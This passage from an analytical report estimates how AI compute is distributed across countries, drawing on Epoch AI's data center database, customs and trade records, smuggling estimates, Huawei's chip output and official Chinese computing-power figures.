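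The method can fail badly when someone misidentifies the cooling equipment. Epoch's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work at all for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

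Permits are a useful check on these databases. Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application usually gives the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total power is a rough guide to the site's size. This method works less well for the largest AI data centers, which increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load.

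Compute estimates are less certain than power estimates because they can be wrong about the type of chip as well as the power. They also depend partly on the ownership estimates described earlier. Epoch uses its figures on who bought which chips to guess what is in a building, and it uses some of its building estimates to work out who owns the chips, as it does for xAI. Epoch says it avoids circularity by using only the independent parts of the ownership data, but agreement between the two datasets is not always independent confirmation.

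### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, the database covered 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power between them, according to Epoch AI. The five largest were all in the United States:

| Data center | Owner | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
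| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

Together they had 28 percent of the power in the database. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less 8-bit speed per watt than the newest Nvidia hardware.

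A few days earlier, Epoch AI had listed only 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts. New Carlisle was then the largest by power, and Colossus 2 had 946 MW and 1.1 million H100e. The extra 300 MW now listed for Colossus 2 accounts for about half of the increase in the total. Most of the rest came from Prometheus, which entered the top five and replaced the only site there outside the United States, a 473 MW data center in Johor, Malaysia.

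The total depends heavily on when Epoch updates its entries for a few very large sites. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2. However, *Largest AI Data Center*, a 2026 analysis that uses Epoch's database, notes that the types and numbers of chips at Colossus 2 are public, which makes its compute estimate more reliable than most.

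The largest sites will probably remain in the United States for some time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also ranks sites by the power they should have when complete. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin comes first, with 2,263 MW expected in 2028, and the next four are in Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Plans can slip, but the database includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems likely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published when the database launched, predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which is close to the latest estimate.

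### What 45 percent coverage means

Epoch estimates that the database covered 45 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. To get this figure, it compares the compute at the sites it tracks with the total from its chip sales database.

Sales figures provide a rough check on the September data. The 86 sites that Globaia republished had 13.9 million H100e at the start of that month. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts their coverage at 44 percent, which implies a world total of about 32 million. Extending Epoch's sales figures at the recent growth rate gives 31 million H100e sold by the end of June. The two totals are close, as expected if chips take about a quarter to go into use.

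The width of the interval matters more than the central figure. If coverage is 78 percent, the missing sites hold about a fifth of the world's AI compute and could not change the country shares much. If it is 30 percent, they hold more than twice as much compute as all the known sites together.

Coverage rose by only one percentage point between mid-September and early November, although Epoch kept adding sites. If the world's AI compute is growing 2.5-fold per year, Epoch had to increase the compute in its database by about 14 percent in those seven weeks just to keep coverage from falling.

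### Which sites are missing?

A database that covers 45 percent of AI compute probably gives inaccurate country shares, because the sites it misses are almost certainly distributed differently across countries from the ones it includes.

American data centers are easier to find and measure. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, and Epoch's researchers search them with AI tools. Elsewhere the rules on publishing permits vary, and without permits it is hard to tell what an owner plans to build next. News coverage also helps. Most sites in the database are American, and 37 of the 99 are in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska or Iowa.

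China is the clearest gap in these databases. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese, and attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources, not to where companies are building. Satellites can photograph China as well as anywhere else, and Epoch has used them to study Zhangbei and Huawei's data center in Horinger. But researchers first need to know where to look, and Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet, especially if their chips were smuggled. After several Chinese supercomputer announcements led to US sanctions, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list in 2022.

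Epoch partly compensates by accepting smaller sites abroad. In the United States it generally includes data centers that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and it sets a lower threshold elsewhere to make the coverage more balanced. Of the six smallest sites in the September data, three were outside the United States: the CoreWeave building in Norway, Alibaba's Zhangbei site and an Australian data center in Melbourne. (The American threshold is not strict, since the other three were a 17 MW installation in Atlanta and two small sites in Georgia and Texas.)

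This lower threshold affects the number of sites in each country much more than the shares of compute. The Norwegian building has less than 0.3 percent of the power in the database, so ten more like it would add less than 3 percent to the total. Missing one campus the size of the Johor data center would matter about as much as missing all ten. Counting sites instead of compute would therefore give a misleading picture of the world outside the United States.

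Small sites are easy to miss everywhere, and Epoch acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. The database will therefore understate the share of AI compute in countries where companies spread their chips over many modest data centers, and overstate it in countries with a few giant campuses. The database also focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later, with some exceptions. This leaves out older buildings that now contain AI chips, unless Epoch has noticed the upgrade, as it did at Zhangbei.

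Some of the missing compute must be American, including chips in Amazon's standard buildings and in older data centers that the big cloud companies have filled with new hardware. American permits and news coverage make US sites easier to find, which probably makes the US share in the database too high. These omissions lower it, and nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out. The data are more useful as a minimum for each country, because if Epoch has found a site and identified its chips correctly, the country has at least that much compute.

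A country's total in these databases is a minimum, and it can rise when researchers find an older data center there, even if nothing new has been built. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) listed 75 sites in early August and 99 by the end of November. Some of the 24 additions were new buildings, but others had been running for months or years before the database included them.

The database lets readers compare each site's host country with its owner's country. Epoch records the owner and likely user of each data center and marks how sure it is. It is confident that CoreWeave owns the chips in the Norway building, but it labels its suggestion that OpenAI uses them "speculative". The building's 50,773 H100e count as Norwegian by location and American by owner.

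## What do customs records show about where the chips went?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so nearly every AI chip installed outside Taiwan and China has crossed at least one border. Researchers can use customs records of those crossings to trace the chips. Unlike databases of sites, this third method can include chips in buildings that nobody has found. Epoch AI used it in its AI Chip Imports explorer, which it launched on October 27, 2026, and updated on November 12. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

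Published trade figures give a product code, a value and a partner country, but not the chip model or the building the chips went to.

### Tariff codes mix AI chips with other goods

Countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. They use the same first six digits and add more of their own. Most international data stop at six digits, which is too coarse to separate AI chips from other electronics. For example, the code for processors, 8542.31, covers both AI and non-AI chips.

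The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but it misses most of them. Four Federal Reserve economists, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that imports under this code are far below what Nvidia's production would suggest. The likely reason is that GPUs usually arrive already built into graphics cards or servers, which have other codes. They therefore add up three six-digit codes:

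| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia DGX, a complete AI server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds a server's AI chips |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics card |

The third example shows how much these customs codes combine AI hardware with other products. Nvidia sells GeForce cards mainly to gamers, but it classifies its AI accelerators under the same code, according to Tom's Hardware. Ordinary servers also share a code with AI servers.

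The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* gives a rough idea of how much of this trade is unrelated to AI. World imports under the three codes averaged $23 billion a month in 2022, mostly before the AI boom, and reached $50 billion in July 2025. If trade in ordinary computers and parts had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have made up nearly half of the July 2025 total.

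Economists measuring AI's effect on trade as a whole use much wider definitions. The World Trade Organization's list has about 100 product lines and covers about 15 percent of world trade, while the three codes cover 2 percent. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a large language model to pick out ten-digit US codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, reports that the model rated 645 of more than 18,000 codes as highly relevant, including one for refined copper. This is a reasonable way to study the trade deficit, but a country's copper imports are a poor measure of how many AI chips it has.

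### Counting each chip once

Adding up imports also counts some chips several times. Suppose a Taiwanese company ships $3 million worth of GPU boards to a factory in Mexico, which builds them into servers and sells the servers to an American data center for $4 million. World import statistics will show $7 million of trade for one set of chips, and $3 million of it will appear to have gone to Mexico.

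The usual correction is to subtract what leaves:

Chips staying in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

Exports here include re-exports, which are goods that leave a country in much the same state as they arrived. The formula works for numbers of chips, but it can fail for dollars. In the example, Mexico imported $3 million and exported $4 million, so the formula would give it minus $1 million of AI hardware. The extra $1 million in exports is the value of the factory's work and the other parts it added. A researcher with only dollar values must estimate how much of each shipment's value comes from AI chips.

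Mexico assembles a lot of hardware for the American market. Its imports under the three codes averaged $1.3 billion a month in 2022 and reached $3.5 billion in July 2025. A significant share came from Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2025, 82 percent of Mexico's exports under these codes went to the United States.

The United States also exports information and communications technology to Mexico. The Census Bureau recorded $24 billion of these exports in the first seven months of 2025, and $57 billion of imports from Mexico in the same category. The category is much broader than AI chips, but Waugh believes some AI-related supply chains cross the border more than once. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Texas, then to Mexico and back, would count as three imports.

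Semiconductor trade figures have looked odd for similar reasons since before the AI boom. South Korea is one of the world's leading chipmakers, yet it buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025). Trade figures record shipments across borders, and a chip can cross several borders before anyone uses it.

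Malaysia's import records are harder to interpret than Mexico's. A chip that arrives in Malaysia may go into a local data center, into a server built for export, or on to another country. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware reported a surge in Taiwanese computer exports to Malaysia. An analyst it cited said buyers might have been rushing to beat an American export rule due to take effect on May 15, or Malaysian companies might have been processing the goods before sending them on. Import figures alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

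In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire ranks countries by how many AI chips they import relative to the size of their economies. Singapore is third, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. He sees this as evidence that demand moved there from China. He may be right, but Malaysia and Thailand also have large electronics industries. In the first seven months of 2025, the United States imported $10 billion of information and communications technology from Malaysia and $19 billion from Thailand. If the ranking doesn't subtract exports, some of these countries could rank high without any smuggling to China.

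### Epoch's 72 and 10 percent

Uncorrected trade data give very different national shares. Of the $272 billion of imports under the three codes in the first half of 2025, the United States received 39 percent, China and Hong Kong 26 percent, the European Union 8 percent and Mexico 6 percent.

Ordinary computers account for only part of the difference from Epoch's figures. Subtracting each place's average imports in 2022 raises the American share to 49 percent, but China's also rises slightly, to 28 percent. Assembly probably explains some of the rest, since hardware bound for American data centers first counts as an import in Mexico and elsewhere. Timing also matters, because China and Hong Kong imported $18.7 billion in March 2025, more than twice as much as in February. De Soyres and colleagues think companies were buying early because they expected restrictions. By July, China's uncorrected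 share had fallen to 19 percent and the American share had risen to 49 percent.

The other large difference is between dollars and compute. China was buying Nvidia's slower H20, so Chinese buyers probably got much less rated compute per dollar than American buyers did.

Epoch AI's estimate combines customs data from around the world with data on domestic production, which it needs because Chinese chips that stay in China never pass through customs. Epoch's summary gives no error range for the 72 and 10 percent figures and does not break down the remaining 18 percent by country.

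An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, describes the results in more detail. By its account, they run through June 2026, and the American share of newly supplied compute has been rising:

| Period | US share of new AI compute |
|---|---|
| Each year from 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% |
| 2025 | about 72% |
| First half of 2026 | 78% |

A newsletter that sells investment ideas is a weak source, but its numbers fit Epoch's other data. Epoch's sales figures imply companies sold roughly 7 million H100e through 2024, 13 million in 2025 and 11 million in the first half of 2026. Weighting the shares in the table by those amounts gives 72 percent for the whole period, the same as Epoch's overall figure. This suggests the newsletter copied the shares correctly, though it doesn't show that Epoch's estimates are right.

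The United States' cumulative share of chips lags its share of new chips. If it kept receiving 78 percent of new chips, its cumulative share would reach about 74 percent by the end of 2026.

The 72 percent is close to the 75 percent that Pilz and colleagues found in their dataset of GPU clusters, but the two figures are for different dates. Theirs was for March 2025, and by then the United States had received only about 64 percent of the world's AI compute, according to the newsletter's figures. If the customs estimates are right, the cluster dataset overstated the American share by around ten percentage points, even though it was missing most of Google's chips.

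According to the newsletter, China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the compute. The average chip sent there therefore had about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere, or a little less.

### When two countries record the same trade differently

Most international shipments leave two records, one in the exporting country and one in the importing country. Researchers call these mirror data, and they compare the two to find errors or hidden trade. The records rarely match exactly, even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan recorded Taiwanese shipments to the United States as follows:

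| Code | US record of imports | Taiwanese record of exports |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $8.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $1.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 8473.30 | $3.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Total | $12.9 billion | $13.3 billion |

The totals are within 3 percent of each other, but the United States recorded more than twice as much as Taiwan did under 8471.50. The two countries apparently put the same goods under different codes. Adding the codes together removes most of the discrepancy, though not in every month. In February 2025, Taiwan recorded $7.3 billion of exports across the three codes, while the United States recorded $5.3 billion of imports. Part of that gap may be goods that left Taiwan in one month and arrived in the next. Over the first seven months of the year, the two totals differed by less than 4 percent.

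The gap between Malaysia's and China's records is much larger. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

Some of the usual explanations can't account for a difference this large. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these costs are too small to explain a sixfold difference in the price of a server. The effects of shipping delays mostly even out over two years.

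Classification could explain more of the gap. In the first half of 2025, the United States recorded $20 billion of imports from Taiwan under code 8473.30, while Taiwan recorded less than $5 billion of exports, and smuggling is not the obvious explanation for that difference. Malaysian exporters may likewise have declared some of the servers as parts or as another kind of computer.

The route goods take may also explain why countries' records differ. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to Singapore and a dealer there sells it to a Chinese company, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China may record an import from Malaysia.

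Smuggling would explain why the Chinese figure is larger. A seller in Malaysia evading American export controls has a reason to hide the shipment or give a false destination, but the Chinese buyer has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, which does not enforce American law. Juniewicz says only that the pattern is "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The gap alone can't prove that the servers contained restricted chips, or any AI chips, and it doesn't identify the sellers or buyers. Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed the gap, because a shipment that neither country recorded as a server doesn't add to it.

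Investigators need records of individual shipments to go further. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for documents and trade data that named specific chips. It also cites press reports that one company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, which is more than the gap between Malaysia and China. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate how many chips went to unauthorized users, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

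At $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, the range of estimates for Nvidia's Blackwell chips when bought as a rack, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 65,000 to 89,000 GPUs. That is 160,000 to 220,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells, and well under half as much if they were the older H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is much higher, at 660,000 H100e. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by then, so moving all the missing servers from Malaysia's total to China's would raise China's share by about one percentage point at most.

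## Why do estimates of China's share run from 5 to 15 percent?

Most of the spread comes from which chips an estimate includes and what unit it uses. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally acquired a little over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, counting only the main brands of chip. Including smuggled chips and smaller Chinese brands raises the share to about 10 percent. It could plausibly be from 8 to 15 percent, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. The share was probably falling in 2026, as the rest of the world added chips faster.

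| China's share | Date | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | March 2025 | 16-bit operations per second | Known GPU clusters in China |
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | H100e | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies acquired legally |
| About 11% | About the end of 2025 | Chip power | The same chips |
| About 10% | 2022 to mid-2026 | AI compute | Chip imports and domestic production |

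The 15 percent estimate comes from a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, and Epoch AI gives the same share for May 2025. The 5 percent estimate comes from Epoch AI's data on chip owners. *Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project, gets 11 percent from the same ownership data. Epoch AI also estimates 10 percent from customs records and domestic production.

Some of these estimates are shares by owner and others are shares by location, but the distinction makes little difference for China. Epoch AI thinks most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China.

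### From 5 to 10 percent

The most detailed public count of Chinese compute is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which lists legal purchases and domestic chips by model. Combining it with Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips gives a total for the end of 2025:

| Source of chips | H100e | Running share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2.3% |
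| Huawei | 700,000 | 5.8% |
| Nine smaller Chinese designers | 200,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 10.0% |

The shares are percentages of a world total of 20.2 million H100e, which is Epoch's 20 million plus the chips from smaller Chinese designers. Smuggled chips don't add to the world total because it already includes them as Nvidia sales. Counting them in China raises China's share and lowers another country's.

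In ChinaTalk's count, legal purchases and Huawei chips alone come to 5.8 percent, close to Epoch's "just over 5 percent". ChinaTalk's figure is higher partly because it includes A100s (Nvidia's flagship before the H100) that Chinese companies bought from 2020 onward, while Epoch's Nvidia data start in 2022. The two figures are close partly because ChinaTalk took many of its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei numbers from Epoch.

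Nearly half of the legally imported compute is in Nvidia's slower H20s. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, but their combined computing power equals that of only 224,000 H100s. Among the smaller Chinese designers, the largest is Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with about 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100s.

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for legal purchases and 560,000 to 1.1 million for domestic chips. Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million. With the other rows unchanged, the low end of Epoch's range would give China 8 percent of the world's AI compute, and the high end would give it nearly 15 percent.

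The customs-based estimate of about 10 percent runs through June 2026, six months later than this count, and the two roughly agree once that gap is accounted for. Suppose that in those six months Huawei delivered 440,000 H100e, half of what Epoch expects for the year, and smuggling continued at its 2025 pace. China would then have had about 2.7 million of the 31 million H100e sold worldwide, or just under 9 percent. Output from the smaller designers would raise that slightly.

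ChinaTalk's own headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, or about an eighth of the world total. It uses a lower estimate for smuggling but includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How much was smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence covers chips that left the legal supply chain and comes mostly from American indictments and investigative journalism. Resale evidence covers the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have talked to vendors. Each successfully smuggled chip should be both diverted and resold, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to similar totals.

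The publicly alleged diversions add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. About 90 percent of that comes from two cases, one involving Supermicro servers and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. The Megaspeed figure is also indirect. According to press reports, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China.

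Epoch AI reduces these figures to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that journalists and the authorities have found a quarter of all smuggling, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This rate is close to a guess, and Epoch's range runs from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). Epoch's median estimate from the diversion evidence is 530,000 H100e.

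Epoch estimates resales by multiplying the number of vendors by how many chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds roughly a fifth for chips that never pass through a reseller whom journalists could find. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

The combined median is 660,000. It is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch gives the diversion evidence more weight, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up. This is a reason not to read much into the difference between, say, 550,000 and 660,000.

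Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
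|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | not estimated separately | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | not estimated separately | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025, H100e | not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is 24 percent higher than CNAS's, but its estimate of their total compute is 54 percent higher. Epoch assumes that 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67 percent, with older A100s making up most of the rest. For 2025, Epoch assumes more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does.

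The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its range for the number of vendors in 2024 from CNAS. All three also depend heavily on a few cases that became public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations emerged, and another case that large could raise it again.

### Why China's share of power is higher

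Chinese-owned chips use more electricity than others for the same rated compute, because many are older and slower and China's chipmakers cannot yet produce designs as efficient as Nvidia's newest ones. The difference is large enough that a 5 percent share of compute corresponds to an 11 percent share of power.

Suppose the world has 100 H100e, of which China owns 5. If China's chips need 2.4 units of power per H100e and all others need 1, China's chips draw 12 units and the rest draw 95. China's share of the power is then 12 out of 107, or 11 percent. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5 percent by power and about 5 percent in H100e, which implies a factor of roughly 2.4.

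Figures for individual data centers support a factor of about this size. Huawei's Horinger site needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, 2.5 times the 0.84 that Colossus 2 needs. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which has H20s, needs 5.3 kilowatts per H100e.

Both the 5 percent and the 11 percent leave out smuggled chips. Those would be another 3 of the 100 H100e in the example, and they need the same power as identical chips elsewhere. Including them would raise China's share of the power to about 14 percent, and chips from smaller Chinese makers would add a little more. China's share of the world's AI hardware on the same date was therefore 5 or 15 percent, depending on the unit and on whether smuggled chips count.

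Power is more useful for planning electricity grids, and H100e for comparing how much computation countries can do. Neither measures how much useful work the chips do. H100e understates what the H20 can do but probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips reach less of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. Epoch reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips may also be less dependable in large clusters, since Nvidia wouldn't service them.

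### Why the cluster dataset gave 15 percent

The estimates differ partly because they are for different dates. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had bought nearly all of the 460,000 H100e of legal imports. They also had about 170,000 H100e from Huawei and 159,000 from smugglers. The total of 790,000 was about 11 percent of the 7 million H100e sold worldwide by then. China's share fell during 2025 because the United States tightened its restrictions on the H20 in April, while sales elsewhere kept growing quickly.

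Some of the remaining difference comes from the unit used to measure computing power. In H100 equivalents, the cluster dataset gives China about 11 percent of the combined American, Chinese and European total. This matches the estimate from chip purchases, but partly by luck, because the dataset is missing H20s and its coverage is uneven.

The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same dataset and called its Chinese figures lower-bound estimates because they include only verified systems. They are a lower bound on the amount of compute in China but not on China's share, because the dataset also missed many chips elsewhere.

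### Huawei's output in 2026

China needs about 10 percent of newly sold compute to keep a 10 percent share, and Huawei provides much less than that. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates how Huawei's production compares with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100e, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

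Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but less than 4 percent as much compute. At the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's compute is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the rated 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch also estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the compute Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year.

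Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch's estimate for 2026 therefore adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. About 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips use a slower type of memory, and 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling in 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the other 80,000 use smuggled memory. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

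The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic, arguing that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures. Huawei made about 530,000 H100e in 2025, and a hundred times that would be more than double what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

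If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace and legal imports stayed near zero, China would have gained roughly 1.4 million H100e in 2026 from Huawei and smugglers. Its total would have reached about 3.4 million, or 7 percent of the projected world stock of 50 million. But the pace of smuggling is uncertain, and the smaller Chinese chip designers may have grown quickly.

### Have legal H200 sales changed the total?

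Large legal purchases of Nvidia's H200 could reverse the decline. The Council on Foreign Relations considered 3 million H200s as a possible export total for 2026. Each H200 counts as about one H100e, so that total would be more than three times Huawei's output that year, and would more than double the compute that was in China at the end of 2025.

There is little sign of sales on that scale. According to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026), Beijing authorized DeepSeek early in the year to buy H200s, some weeks after Washington allowed limited sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that regulatory uncertainty had stalled the sales by March. Nvidia then moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, for which it had confirmed orders from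 American companies.

No total for H200 deliveries in 2026 appears to be public. With about 40 million H100e sold worldwide by September, every 100,000 H200s would add only a quarter of a percentage point to China's share.

### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's better-documented AI data centers, a campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with 170 MW of IT power. Its Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips have an estimated computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch puts the campus's capital cost at $6.4 billion.

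The researchers dated the buildings from satellite images. They judged the first one operational in June 2025, partly because the cooling-tower fans left colored streaks in the image, as objects do when they move while a satellite is photographing them. A second was ready by May 2026, and a third by August. Epoch AI expected a fourth to start up in late December, bringing the site to 104,000 H100e. For at least some buildings, the estimate multiplies the number of chips the building can hold by 76 percent, the reported share of rack space in use in the surrounding district. If Huawei fills more of its rack space than its neighbors do, the estimate is too low.

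In early November 2026, Epoch put Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Later that month, Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent. Horinger's IT power is a higher share of Colossus 2's, at 14 percent, because its chips are less efficient. These percentages compare two sites and are not shares of national compute. Horinger probably holds only about 3 percent of the AI compute in China.

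An official local figure gives a loose check on Epoch's estimate for Horinger, which was 19,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Lian (2026) writes that Hohhot's total computing power had passed 125,000 petaFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) and that 96 percent of it was for AI. If the figure refers to 16-bit speed, the AI portion equals about 121,000 H100e, and Epoch's estimate for Horinger is about a sixth of that. This share is plausible because other companies also have data centers in Hohhot, but an estimate two or three times as high would be plausible too.

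### What China's own figures imply

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The Chinese news site Huanqiu adds that this figure is measured at 16-bit precision.

An H100 performs 0.99 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, half its 8-bit speed. Dividing 1.59 million PFLOPS by 0.99 gives 1.6 million H100e. This assumes that Chinese chips, like the H100, are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A chip with no 8-bit mode would count for half as much.

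The official total fits the count from chip purchases reasonably well. Legal imports and domestic chips came to about 1.36 million H100e, and smuggled chips raise that to 2.02 million. If the government's total of 1.6 million includes every chip, about 240,000 H100e were smuggled, slightly below the bottom of Epoch's range. But the official total doesn't rule out Epoch's median, because some chips sold in late 2025 were not yet running and owners of smuggled chips may not report them.

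Later official figures also look plausible. The table applies the same conversion to a June figure from Exame and a September figure from 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 1,000 PFLOPS.

| Date | Official figure | H100e | Share of chips sold worldwide | Share if chips take a quarter to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
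| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million | 8% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 2,180 EFLOPS | 2.2 million | 7% | 9% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million | 7% | 8% |

The last column is probably the fairer comparison if the government counts only working equipment. By this measure, China added about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for the year would be 660,000, and smuggling at the 2025 pace would add 360,000, for a similar total of 1.02 million.

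The official figures are inconsistent. The industry ministry's figure for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, according to People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. Half a year later, the National Data Administration's figure was twice as high. The increase is equivalent to about 800,000 H100e, which seems too much for six months. The two agencies may count differently, or the government may have found more existing data centers. For June 2026, a data-administration institute put the total at 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 10 percent above the ministry's figure.

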